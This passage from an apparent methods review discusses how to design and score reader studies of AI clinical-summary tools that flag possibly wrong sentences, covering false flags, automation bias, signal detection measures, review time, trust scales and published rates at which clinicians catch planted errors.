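Highlighted summaries in a study also need about as many false flags as the tool produces in practice. If every flag marks an error, readers can learn to report each flagged passage as wrong without opening the source record, and d_f will be too high. At the rates Bedi and colleagues reported, a 30-sentence summary would have about two to seven flags. If only one marks an error, the other one to six are false. In mammography, the computer's false marks outnumber its correct ones. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the computer's marks.

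Researchers can get realistic false flags by running the detector on the corrected summaries and keeping the flags it produces. Placing false flags at random is simpler, but probably produces more flags that are easy to dismiss than a real detector would. For example, a flag on the patient's age is easier to dismiss than one on a complicated sentence about medication changes. Flag precision also depends on how common errors are, so planting many errors makes a tool look more precise.

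False flags can also cause new errors, which the break-even formula leaves out. When the software in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues wrongly warned about a safe drug, students failed to prescribe it 64 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for safe drugs when the software was off. A clinician could similarly respond to a false flag by deleting a correct request for a kidney test from a discharge summary. Researchers should count such changes and set them against the errors that readers catch, using the same severity weights.

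### What readers infer from unmarked text

Readers may take unmarked text to be correct, and a similar risk is known from mammography. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, proposed that people come to rely on a computer's marks and therefore miss visible cancers that it leaves unmarked. In their experiments, volunteers missed fewer cancers when the marks were right and more when they were wrong.

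The effect may be stronger when the tool explicitly labels something as fine. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested messages beside a mammogram instead of marks on it. Some students saw a message only when the computer flagged a possible cancer, while others saw one on every image, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent". The computer's result affected the number of cancers students missed more when every image had a message. In one of the four experiments, however, students missed more cancers when the message said "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They also had no control group that saw no messages at all.

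A summarizing tool that colours supported sentences green gives the equivalent of the "Cancer Absent" message. A study that shows only red flags may therefore underestimate how much such a tool reduces error detection, so researchers should test the display that clinicians will use.

Readers might miss an unflagged error because they think unmarked text is safe, or because flags elsewhere in the summary took up their time and attention. To separate these explanations, researchers can plant errors in some summaries that have no flags and tell readers that the highlighting is on. Flags can't distract readers there, so any drop in detection would have to come from trust in the tool or habits formed on earlier summaries. Kunar and Watson included both situations. In their first experiment, volunteers missed the most cancers when a box marked the wrong place and fewer when the image had no box,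 which suggests that distraction is part of the problem.

Volunteers who did notice a cancer outside a box were also more likely to call it benign, although the same laboratory has not found this in every experiment. A clinician might likewise notice an odd dose but leave it uncorrected because the tool didn't flag it, so a study should record suspicions as well as corrections.

Studies of text offer some direct evidence on whether people treat unmarked text as safe, but it is mixed. We can calculate how much unmarked text translators changed from the editing rates that Sarti and colleagues reported. Among translators working into Dutch, those without highlights edited 11 to 12 percent of the text that the highlighting would have left unmarked, while those with highlights edited 6 to 8 percent, which fits the idea. But among translators working into Italian, the figure was 3 or 4 percent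 without highlights and 8 to 14 percent with them. Each condition had only three translators per language, so the differences may come from the individual translators rather than the highlighting, and many edits change style rather than correct mistakes.

### What readers are told about the flags

Simply telling readers to keep checking unmarked text may not be enough to stop them missing errors. Lyell and colleagues told students that the software was highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. The students still missed 78 percent of the errors that the software failed to warn about.

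Kunar and Watson tested the effect of the wording. In their first experiment, they told some volunteers that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers and others that the boxes could make them miss one. The two groups performed about equally well. In the second, they told one group to use the boxes and the other to ignore them because they were often incorrect. Volunteers given the stronger warning missed fewer cancers when a box marked the wrong place, though the statistical evidence was weak. They did no better on images without a box, the closest match to a summary without flags. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, instead of one in two, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. Hospitals that buy highlighting software are also unlikely to tell their doctors to ignore it.

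More specific instructions may work better than general warnings. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI output. They found that general warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one set of experiments they improved error checking in three kinds of task. Clinicians using a summarizing tool could be told, for example, that the highlighting often misses drugs that doctors have stopped.

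The instructions should also tell readers that highlighting can flag correct text and miss errors. Kamei and colleagues told readers that highlighted text was not necessarily wrong, which prepares them for false flags but not for unflagged errors. If researchers tell readers that the tool flags about seven in ten errors, that should be true of the summaries in the study. Readers in the no-highlight arm need the same general instructions about taking care and using the source record, or the comparison will mix the effect of the flags with the effect of those instructions. Ideally, researchers would use the real tool's own wording and publish it in full.

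Changing when the flags appear may help more than changing the instructions. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret digital mammograms before they see the computer's marks, and not to disregard a finding because the computer left it unmarked. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that volunteers missed fewer cancers overall when the marks appeared only after a first search, with no increase in false alarms. A reader study could add a group that sees the flags only after reading the whole summary, but those clinicians would lose some of the time that highlighting is supposed to save.

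## Measuring detection, review time and trust

The rates in the break-even formula depend on what researchers count as catching an error. Suppose 100 readers review the invented discharge summary, and the highlighting flags the incorrect apixaban dose. Researchers could count the readers who caught the error in at least four ways.

| What counts as caught | Readers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Opened the part of the source record that gives the dose | 90 |
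| Marked the sentence as wrong or doubtful | 80 |
| Changed the sentence | 70 |
| Changed the dose to 5 mg twice a day | 60 |

Ten readers opened the medication list but didn't notice the mismatch. Another ten marked the sentence and left the correction to someone else. Seventy changed the sentence, and ten of those deleted the dose, asked the family doctor to confirm it or typed "5 mg once a day". Depending on which of these actions count as detection, the same 100 reviews give a detection rate between 60 and 90 percent.

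The order isn't strict, because a clinician who knows the usual dose may mark the sentence without opening the record. The strictest definition also needs a rule for queries. "Apixaban, please confirm dose" protects the patient if the family doctor follows it up, but a reader who wrote that beside every drug would not have detected any errors. A reader can also delete "No known drug allergies" without adding the penicillin allergy to the summary.

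In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the measured benefit of highlighting depended on how detection was defined. Without highlights, clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions in the answer key. With highlights, the rate was 79.0 percent if system flags counted as detections, but 60.3 percent if only the clinicians' own marks counted, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. GPT-5 then checked 70 of the edited summaries. Editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both arms, so the highlights made no difference by this measure. The edited text matters most to the patient because the next doctor will read it, but GPT-5 scored it rather than a clinician.

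### Marking errors or editing the summary

Detection is easy to score when readers mark errors, but readers asked to do this know that there are errors to find. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people trying to complete a task seldom stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. An instruction to mark every mistake is a strong prompt that clinicians don't get on the ward.

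It can also make readers mark too much. Clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues highlighted about 33 supposed omissions per review, and only 15 percent matched the answer key. Some of the mismatch is probably because the clinicians disagreed with GPT-5 about what is important.

Researchers can instead ask readers to edit the summary until it is ready to sign, as they would at work, and then compare the draft with the final text. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, made this comparison for 200 real notes drafted by AI scribes. Software aligned each draft with the clinician's version word by word and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The team grouped these into 713 units of one or more whole sentences, and eight coders classified the changes in each unit. The coders' agreement was only moderate,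 at 0.568 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Planted errors make scoring easier, because the researchers only need to check whether the final summary gives apixaban 5 mg twice a day. They still have to read the edit, because a reader who adds "for irregular heartbeat" after the apixaban dose has changed the sentence but left the error in place. Guo and colleagues found medication changes in 27 percent of the edited units, and many of these added a detail such as a route or frequency. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the clinicians edited 51 percent of flagged sentences and 58 percent of unflagged ones. With that much editing, counting every changed sentence as a detection would credit readers with catching many errors they never noticed.

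Edits still don't show when a reader doubted a statement but left it unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues separate four steps that studies often treat as one: doubting a statement, trying to check it, checking it successfully, and relying on it or not. In one experiment they describe, 77 people did tasks with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Some who relied too heavily on the model hesitated over the false information but still accepted it.

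Researchers can use both readers' edits and their reported doubts if they score the edits first. After a reader submits the last summary, the researchers can show some of the summaries again and ask which statements the reader had doubted. The edits give the detection rate, and the answers help explain the missed errors. Asking earlier would lead the reader to hunt for errors in the remaining summaries.

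### Hits and false alarms

A reader who challenges every sentence catches every error, so researchers can use signal detection theory to separate skill at finding errors from a tendency to suspect them. The theory analyses decisions in which people must pick out a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to people who monitor AI systems, and covers both whether the cues to a problem are available to the person and whether the person can detect them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to correcting an AI's draft.

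In a reader study, the hit rate H is the share of planted errors that the reader corrects, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of correct statements that the reader wrongly changes. Checking a correct statement against the record without changing it does not count as a false alarm, and neither does a change of style.

Signal detection theory assumes that every sentence gives the reader some impression of being wrong, which varies from sentence to sentence but is stronger on average for errors. The reader challenges a sentence when the impression passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression for errors and the average for correct sentences. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses this distance in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell errors from correct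 sentences. The response criterion, c, describes where the reader puts the cut-off. At 0 the reader leans neither way, and a higher value means the reader is more reluctant to challenge anything.

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

Suppose each reader reviews a set of summaries with 20 planted errors and 300 correct sentences. The table compares a no-highlight arm with two possible outcomes of highlighting.

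| | Errors corrected (of 20) | Correct sentences changed (of 300) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 10 | 6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Highlights, outcome A | 14 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Highlights, outcome B | 14 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

In both outcomes the hit rate rises from 50 to 70 percent. In outcome A, readers also change three times as many correct sentences, and d′ stays the same. They have become readier to challenge text, and an instruction to be more suspicious might have had the same effect. In outcome B they catch the extra errors without any extra false alarms, so the highlighting has helped them tell wrong sentences from right ones. (The criterion falls slightly in outcome B although the cut-off hasn't moved, because c measures from the midpoint between the two averages, and the midpoint has shifted.)

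Outcome A may still be worthwhile, since four more corrected errors could justify 12 needless changes if the errors are wrong doses and the changes are harmless. But a study that reported only hits would score the two outcomes the same. Peh and colleagues recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that readers who are too suspicious will wrongly reject some of them. For example, a summary could include an apixaban dose of 2.5 mg twice a day that looks wrong but is correct because a pharmacist lowered it.

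One summary contains too few errors to measure a reader's d′. If a reader corrects both errors in the 30-sentence summary, the hit rate is 1 and d′ is infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues describe, is to add one half to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and one to the numbers of errors and correct sentences. A reader with no false alarms among the 28 correct sentences then gets a d′ of about 1.1, 2.1 or 3.1 for correcting none, one or both of the errors. Because one lucky catch raises d′ by about one standard deviation, researchers need to combine many summaries.

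Omissions are harder to fit to this method because there is no wrong sentence to challenge and no obvious count of correct ones. Researchers can instead use the sentences of the source record as the units, as Bedi and colleagues did, or report how many omissions readers wrongly claim per summary.

### The best cut-off depends on the flag

Peh and colleagues also give a formula for the best cut-off. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the reader's impression would be if the sentence were wrong than if it were correct. The reader should challenge a sentence when that ratio exceeds

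β* = [P(correct) / P(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

P(correct) and P(error) are the probabilities that a sentence is correct or wrong. V_CR is the value of leaving a correct sentence alone, V_H is the value of a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. The more errors matter compared with needless changes, the less evidence a reader should require before changing a sentence.

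In the invented summary, 28 sentences are correct and 2 are wrong, so the first part of the formula, the ratio of correct to wrong sentences, is 14. With highlighting, the ratio is 1 for the two flagged sentences, one of which is wrong, and 27 for the 28 unmarked sentences, one of which is also wrong. If the costs stay the same, a reader who makes the best use of the flags will need a fourteenth as much evidence as before to challenge flagged text and almost twice as much to challenge unmarked text. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) also concludes that the best strategy for alerting systems in general uses two criteria.

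So even an ideal reader would miss more unflagged errors with the highlighting on. Some of the loss that the three-way comparison measures is a reasonable response to informative flags, and only the rest is automation bias. The ideal reader's loss may still be unacceptable if the unflagged errors are the dangerous ones, because the greater harm from missing them lowers the cut-off again. Researchers should report hits and false alarms separately for flagged and unmarked text, because a single d′ for the whole summary would blend two criteria.

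Signal detection theory is also limited in this setting because it describes a judgement made from an impression, whereas a clinician can open the record and check the summary against it. A low d′ may mean that readers couldn't recognise the errors or that they didn't check the record. To tell which, researchers need to know which parts of the summary and record readers viewed, and for how long.

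### Review time

Total time runs from when the summary appears to when the reader submits it. Hospitals care about this figure, but it depends on the length of the record. Bedi and colleagues randomly assigned documents to the two arms, and by chance the arm with highlights got more transcripts of clinic visits and fewer hospital records. In the source collections, transcripts average 52 sentences and hospital records 115. They therefore also reported seconds per source sentence, which corrects for most of that imbalance. This adjustment assumes that readers go through the whole record. If highlights let them skip most of it, a low time per sentence could mean that they read quickly or that they read very little.

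Visits to the source record show more directly what readers checked. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a display in which clicking a summary sentence opens the original note at the best-matching sentence. They measured how usable 46 clinicians found the display, not whether the clinicians caught errors. A reader study using such a display could log every click, which would show whether a reader who missed the allergy error ever opened the allergy list, and whether readers with highlights checked fewer unmarked sentences than readers without them.

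A visit to the source is only an attempt to check the summary. The display opens one source sentence for each summary sentence, so a reader who clicks on "lisinopril" as a current medication may see the admission note that lists it but not the order that stopped it two days later. Readers who keep the record open beside the summary may also check facts without clicking, and the log won't record those checks.

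Time per error corrected combines speed and detection, and can be very misleading. Suppose that without highlights a reader takes 12 minutes to correct six of eight errors, or 2 minutes per error. With highlights, the reader takes 6 minutes to correct four, or 1.5 minutes per error. The second review looks more efficient, but two more errors enter the patient's record. Whether saving six minutes justifies that depends on which errors were missed, and the ratio doesn't show this.

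Peh and colleagues never let speed raise a score in their test, because a candidate who sends the AI's output unread is always the fastest. They report time only for people who met the passing standard. That works for an exam but could mislead in a comparison of study arms, because highlighting may change which readers meet the standard, and the researchers would then be timing different kinds of reader in each arm. It is better to time everyone and to state in advance how far detection may fall before a faster review stops counting as a gain.

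Time limits distort averages too. Suppose five reviews without highlights would take 6, 7, 8, 12 and 17 minutes, and five with highlights would take 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The averages are 10 and 8 minutes, so highlighting saves two minutes. If the software ends every review at 11 minutes, the average without highlights drops to 8.6 and most of the saving disappears. If the researchers discard the two reviews that ran out of time, that average drops to 7, and highlighting seems to slow readers down by a minute. A time limit also affects detection, since a reader who never reached the last paragraph will miss the errors in it. The researchers should report how many reviews hit the limit in each arm and how much of the summary those readers had read.

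Some readers rewrite the draft from scratch instead of reviewing it. One of the three clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues did this for most summaries and said they relied less on the annotations as a result. This can be a sensible choice, since doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would need to write their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). But the recorded time then measures writing rather than review, and a planted error can disappear with the replaced text without the reader having noticed it.

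Researchers often identify rewriting by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists it among the usual measures for AI-drafted messages. Edit distance can't measure detection, because correcting 2.5 mg to 5 mg changes one number while a new greeting changes a dozen words. But researchers can use it to set a threshold in advance for what counts as a rewrite. They should keep rewrites in the main comparison, since highlighting may affect how many readers discard the draft, and then repeat the analysis without them.

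### How hard the review feels

One review can be more tiring than another that takes the same time. The standard measure of perceived workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at a NASA research centre in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six ratings.

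The separate ratings are more informative here than the total. If highlighting lowers mental demand by 15 points and false flags raise frustration by 15, an equally weighted total does not change. Researchers often shorten the questionnaire, though. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, a trial of an AI scribe with 40 clinicians, used only the ratings for effort, mental demand and time pressure. In a study of highlighting, that selection would leave out frustration, the rating most likely to reflect annoyance at false flags. It would also leave out the reader's opinion of their own performance, which researchers could compare with the errors the reader caught.

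A low workload score on NASA-TLX can mean either that the tool made checking easier or that the reader stopped checking. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals. None used a validated instrument to measure automation bias or the burden of verifying the AI's output. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study in emergency departments, suggests that AI may replace the work of writing with watching for mistakes, and recommends measuring writing, editing and vigilance separately. In a reader study, the detection rate and the log of visits to the record can show whether a lighter workload came from less checking.

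### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on a system. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, argue that a study which records only what people do with a system hasn't measured trust. A doctor with 12 patients waiting may distrust the highlighting and still sign every unmarked sentence, while a careful doctor may trust it and still check everything out of habit. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

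Researchers can measure a reader's reliance on highlighting by counting the unmarked sentences the reader accepts without opening the record, and the unmarked errors that remain in the final summary. The second count is better evidence of over-reliance, because most unmarked sentences are correct and readers don't have time to check them all.

The most widely used questionnaire for measuring trust as an attitude is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the ratings for the five negative statements and average all 12, which treats distrust as the opposite of trust.

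Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale from one to the other. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of answers, but they think the split might arise only because some statements are negatively worded, and they consider the total score usable. Reporting both scores takes no extra effort, and the difference could matter for highlighting because a reader may find the flags dependable and still be wary of what they leave out.

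The word "system" in a trust questionnaire can also be ambiguous, because a tool that summarizes and highlights uncertainty has two functions, and a reader may trust one but not the other. Researchers could ask about each separately, but they should test the new wording first, because Scharowski and colleagues warn that rewording a questionnaire can change what it measures. Single questions that researchers write themselves, such as the five-point trust rating that Bedi and colleagues used, are quicker but hard to compare between studies.

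Trust should match how well the tool works, so neither a high score nor a low one is good in itself. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available questionnaires, describes one that asks people to estimate how often a robot will meet certain criteria. The same idea suits highlighting, where researchers can ask, "Out of ten errors, how many would the highlighting mark?" If the tool marks seven and the reader answers nine or ten, the difference measures how much the reader overtrusts it.

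### Before and after an unflagged error

Measuring trust only at the end of a study mixes what readers expected with what they learned. A reader who has seen the flags mark every error so far has some reason to trust them. How readers respond after the highlighting misses an error matters more for safety.

McGrath and colleagues developed a three-statement version of the Trust in Automation Scale for repeated use, because answering the full scale's 12 statements interrupts the work. In one experiment, people read a story in which an AI assistant had recommended a good or a bad phone plan the last time they used it. Average trust on the short version was 5.22 after the good plan and 2.66 after the bad one. The short version clearly responds to a described failure, but different people read the two stories, and none of them had used the assistant. It also contains only positive statements,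 so it can't track distrust separately.

Researchers could measure trust after several summaries in which the highlighting flagged every error, present a summary with an unflagged error, and then measure trust again. Readers who miss the error won't know that the tool failed, so their trust may stay high or even rise. The researchers therefore have to separate readers who caught the error from those who didn't. They can also point out the error to those who missed it, but only near the end of the study, because the disclosure will affect every later review.

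A second group should go through the same sequence without an unflagged error, because trust may change with practice or fatigue, and the questions alone may make readers more careful. After the second measurement, both groups should read summaries that contain unflagged errors, to show whether the readers whose trust fell also check more unmarked text. A fall in trust isn't always the right response, however. If the researchers told readers at the start that the tool flags seven in ten errors, they should have expected a miss, and a reader who keeps checking as before may have understood the tool correctly.

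## How often clinicians catch planted errors without highlighting

The more errors clinicians catch on their own, the less highlighting can add. If they already catch 90 percent, highlighting can raise the rate by at most 10 points, while misplaced trust in unmarked text could lower it by much more. Published rates for clinicians checking text without highlights range from about a quarter to more than 90 percent. Most of these rates come from tasks that only resemble checking a discharge summary, such as answering patients' messages, proofreading radiology reports and judging a chatbot's answers.

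### Errors in drafted replies to patients

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages each. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physician's edits addressed them.

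One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two failed to respond to an emergency. Biro and Ratwani explain in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that one misstated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and the other did not address possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the patient with signs of ketoacidosis was a child, and the draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians caught that error.

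Physicians did little better on the other errors. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct each one adequately, so the detection rates were between 25 and 35 percent. One physician corrected all four errors. Five of 20 physicians catching an error is compatible with a true detection rate of about 11 to 47 percent, so the study can't show that any error was harder to catch than the others. For the same reason, it is weak support for Fox and colleagues' view that physicians notice omissions about as well as other errors.

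For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent the reply without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 failed to fix the error, another four to eight must have edited the draft without fully correcting it. If the researchers had counted any edit as a catch, the detection rate would have been 55 to 65 percent, about twice the real figure. But counting only full corrections can hide partial successes. A physician who told the patient with the possible clot to book an appointment that week might have noticed the danger but understated it.

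Afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted them, 16 said the drafts reduced mental workload and 14 agreed that they were accurate, according to PcMED Project. Fifteen considered the drafts safe to use, though at least 14 of those 15 had sent a reply containing an error. The high ratings are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and physicians who missed an error had no reason to rate the drafts lower.

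The researchers suggest that the many good drafts made the physicians less watchful, and that people find it hard to think of another diagnosis once they have read a plausible one. Both explanations are reasonable, but every message came with a draft, so we can't know how many of the physicians would have recognised the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. Some may not have known that the vaccination guidance had changed. Highlighting is more likely to help a reader who didn't check than one who checked and didn't know the answer.

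Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical passages, such as drug names, so that doctors verify them. This would highlight text based on its importance rather than its chance of being wrong. It would have highlighted the misspelled drug name, but the reply about stomach viruses had no sentence about ketoacidosis to highlight.

(Errors survive review in real care too. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health, residents edited a smaller share of AI-drafted hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, and senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, as Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports.)

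### Wrong advice is a different problem

In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in diagnostic advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the design. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the flawed advice did significantly worse on a combined score for diagnostic reasoning.

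The result shows that bad advice from a chatbot can mislead physicians even after a course in AI literacy. We can't tell whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. The size of the difference is also hard to interpret, because the comparison group received good advice and no group worked without a chatbot. The average also includes physicians who never consulted the chatbot and so couldn't be misled by it, which makes the effect on the rest look smaller.

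The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

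These radiologists and the physicians with the invented cases had the information they needed to judge for themselves. Someone checking a summary may need to look elsewhere. Even the best cardiologist would have to open the record to find the wrong apixaban dose in the invented discharge summary, though the error would then be obvious. Experience protects against wrong advice because experts can compare it with their own better-informed judgment, but it may help much less when a reader needs to check the record and doesn't.

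The scores also measure different things. A physician who rejects a chatbot's wrong diagnosis can still lose marks by choosing another wrong one, but a reader who corrects the apixaban dose has caught the error whatever else they do. A fall in diagnostic score therefore can't serve as the baseline detection rate for judging highlighting. The reply about the sick child involves both tasks, because the physician had to notice what the draft left out and also work out the likely diagnosis from the message.

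### Radiologists who know they are looking for errors

Radiologists have done far better at proofreading reports. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes a study in which Roman Gertz and colleagues in Cologne planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports. The errors included missing words, wrong insertions, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Six radiologists looked for them. The two senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent on average, while the two attending radiologists (qualified specialists) and two residents (still in training) averaged 80.0 percent. The best reader caught 94.7 percent.

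*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen et al., 2026) used the same five error categories in Chinese emergency reports and found a much wider range. Twelve radiologists each read 100 reports, half of which contained planted errors, 64 in total.

| Readers (four of each) | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 72 to 94 percent |
| Attending radiologists | 66 to 70 percent |
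| Residents | 36 to 53 percent |

The 12 readers caught an average of 65 percent of the planted errors. Each raised false alarms on only 2 to 8 percent of the reports, so they weren't simply challenging everything. Even the fastest reader spent 109 seconds per report, and the slowest spent 193.

Six of the readers worked under conditions meant to match those of a language model given only instructions. The other six worked under conditions matched to a model that had also seen six example reports, and they caught 70 percent of the errors, compared with 59 percent for the first group. Seeing examples of typical errors might help people find more of them, but the groups were made up of different people, so the second group might just have had better proofreaders.

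Readers missed different errors. Two attending radiologists in the first group caught 69 and 66 percent of the errors, but their agreement on which errors they caught was only 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance. If their misses were independent, together they would have caught about 89 percent. This is mildly encouraging for highlighting, because when one competent reader catches an error that another misses, the miss is probably a lapse of attention, and a flag can draw attention to the error. A flag is less likely to help with an error that nobody recognises even when looking straight at it.

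These rates probably overstate how well the same doctors would check a summary, because many of the errors contradicted another part of the same report. A radiology report usually describes the scan in detail under "findings" and then gives a short "impression". In one example from the Chinese reports, the findings put a bone fragment in the left little finger and the impression put it in the right. In another, the size of a liver lesion was given as 1.2 mm instead of 1.2 cm. The readers had no scans, but they could find such errors by comparing one part of the report with another. They would have needed the scan only to tell which finger was correct. A wrong allergy statement in a discharge summary may not contradict anything else in the summary, so readers may not be able to find it this way.

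There is no sign that the planted errors were easier to catch than natural ones. Shen and colleagues also used 50 reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals. One resident caught 61.7 percent of those errors and one attending radiologist caught 71.7 percent, both a little higher than the rates for readers of the same rank on planted errors. This is weak evidence, because there was only one reader at each rank and somebody had already found these natural errors. Shen and colleagues describe their main figures as a stress test and warn against reading them as detection rates for routine practice.

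Shen and colleagues cite a proofreading study of head CT reports in which human readers caught only 33 to 69 percent of factual errors.

### Trainees without anything to look up

Telling clinicians to judge a text isn't enough by itself to make them catch its errors. In *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), 137 trainee general practitioners in China judged ChatGPT's answers to medical exam questions, along with its explanations, as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Half of the answers were wrong, and these were the model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. The trainees worked in supervised groups so that they couldn't consult reference material.

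The trainees rejected 26 percent of the wrong answers and 14 percent of the correct ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their overall accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for accepting every answer, and their average d′ was 0.39. The study defines a "hit" as accepting a correct answer, so its 86 percent hit rate is not a detection rate for errors. If a hit instead means rejecting a wrong answer, the two rejection rates give a response criterion of about 0.9, which means the trainees were also very reluctant to reject an answer.

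Accuracy was lowest on questions about clinical cases, where ChatGPT was also wrong most often.

### What could explain the spread

| Study | Text and instruction | What readers could check against | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and Ratwani | Replies to patients; edit and send | The patient's message | Error adequately corrected | 25–35% of readers per error |
| RSNA | Radiology reports; find errors | Other parts of the report | Error identified | 80–89% on average, by rank |
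| Shen and colleagues | Radiology reports; find errors | Other parts of the report, no scans | Error identified | 36–94%, by reader |
| *Integrating AI into clinical education* | Exam answers; judge each one | Own knowledge | Wrong answer rejected | 26% |
| NEJM Clinician | Diagnostic advice; optional use after AI course | The case description | Diagnostic reasoning score | Lower with wrong advice |

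Spelling mistakes allow a rough comparison between the first and third rows, because spotting them takes little medical judgement. The radiologists in the study by Shen and colleagues caught about two thirds of them, whereas at most seven of Biro and colleagues' 20 physicians fixed the misspelled drug name. The languages and texts differ, but the gap is consistent with people catching more mistakes when finding them is their only task. People can also miss more unusual problems when nobody has told them what to look for. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, reports that only 7 of 17 radiologists who didn't know the study's purpose noticed that AI had made some of the X-rays.

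Scoring may also explain part of the gap. The radiologists got credit for identifying a problem, while the physicians had to correct it. Counting every edited reply as a catch would raise the physicians' rate to 55 to 65 percent, close to the radiologists' average of 65 percent in the Chinese study. That would be an overcount, since many of the edits must have been unrelated to the error, but the true share of physicians who suspected something lies between that figure and their scored catch rate.

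The trainees' result is better explained by what they could check. Like the radiologists, they had to judge the text, but they had no second statement or reference to compare it with. Their inexperience probably mattered too, though its effect varies between studies. Residents in Cologne did as well as attending radiologists, while those in the Chinese study did much worse.

Clinicians can catch errors even in a hurried check if they have access to a source. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The drafts also had six omissions, but the same physicians left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes when they wrote those notes by hand, which suggests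 the missing details mattered little.

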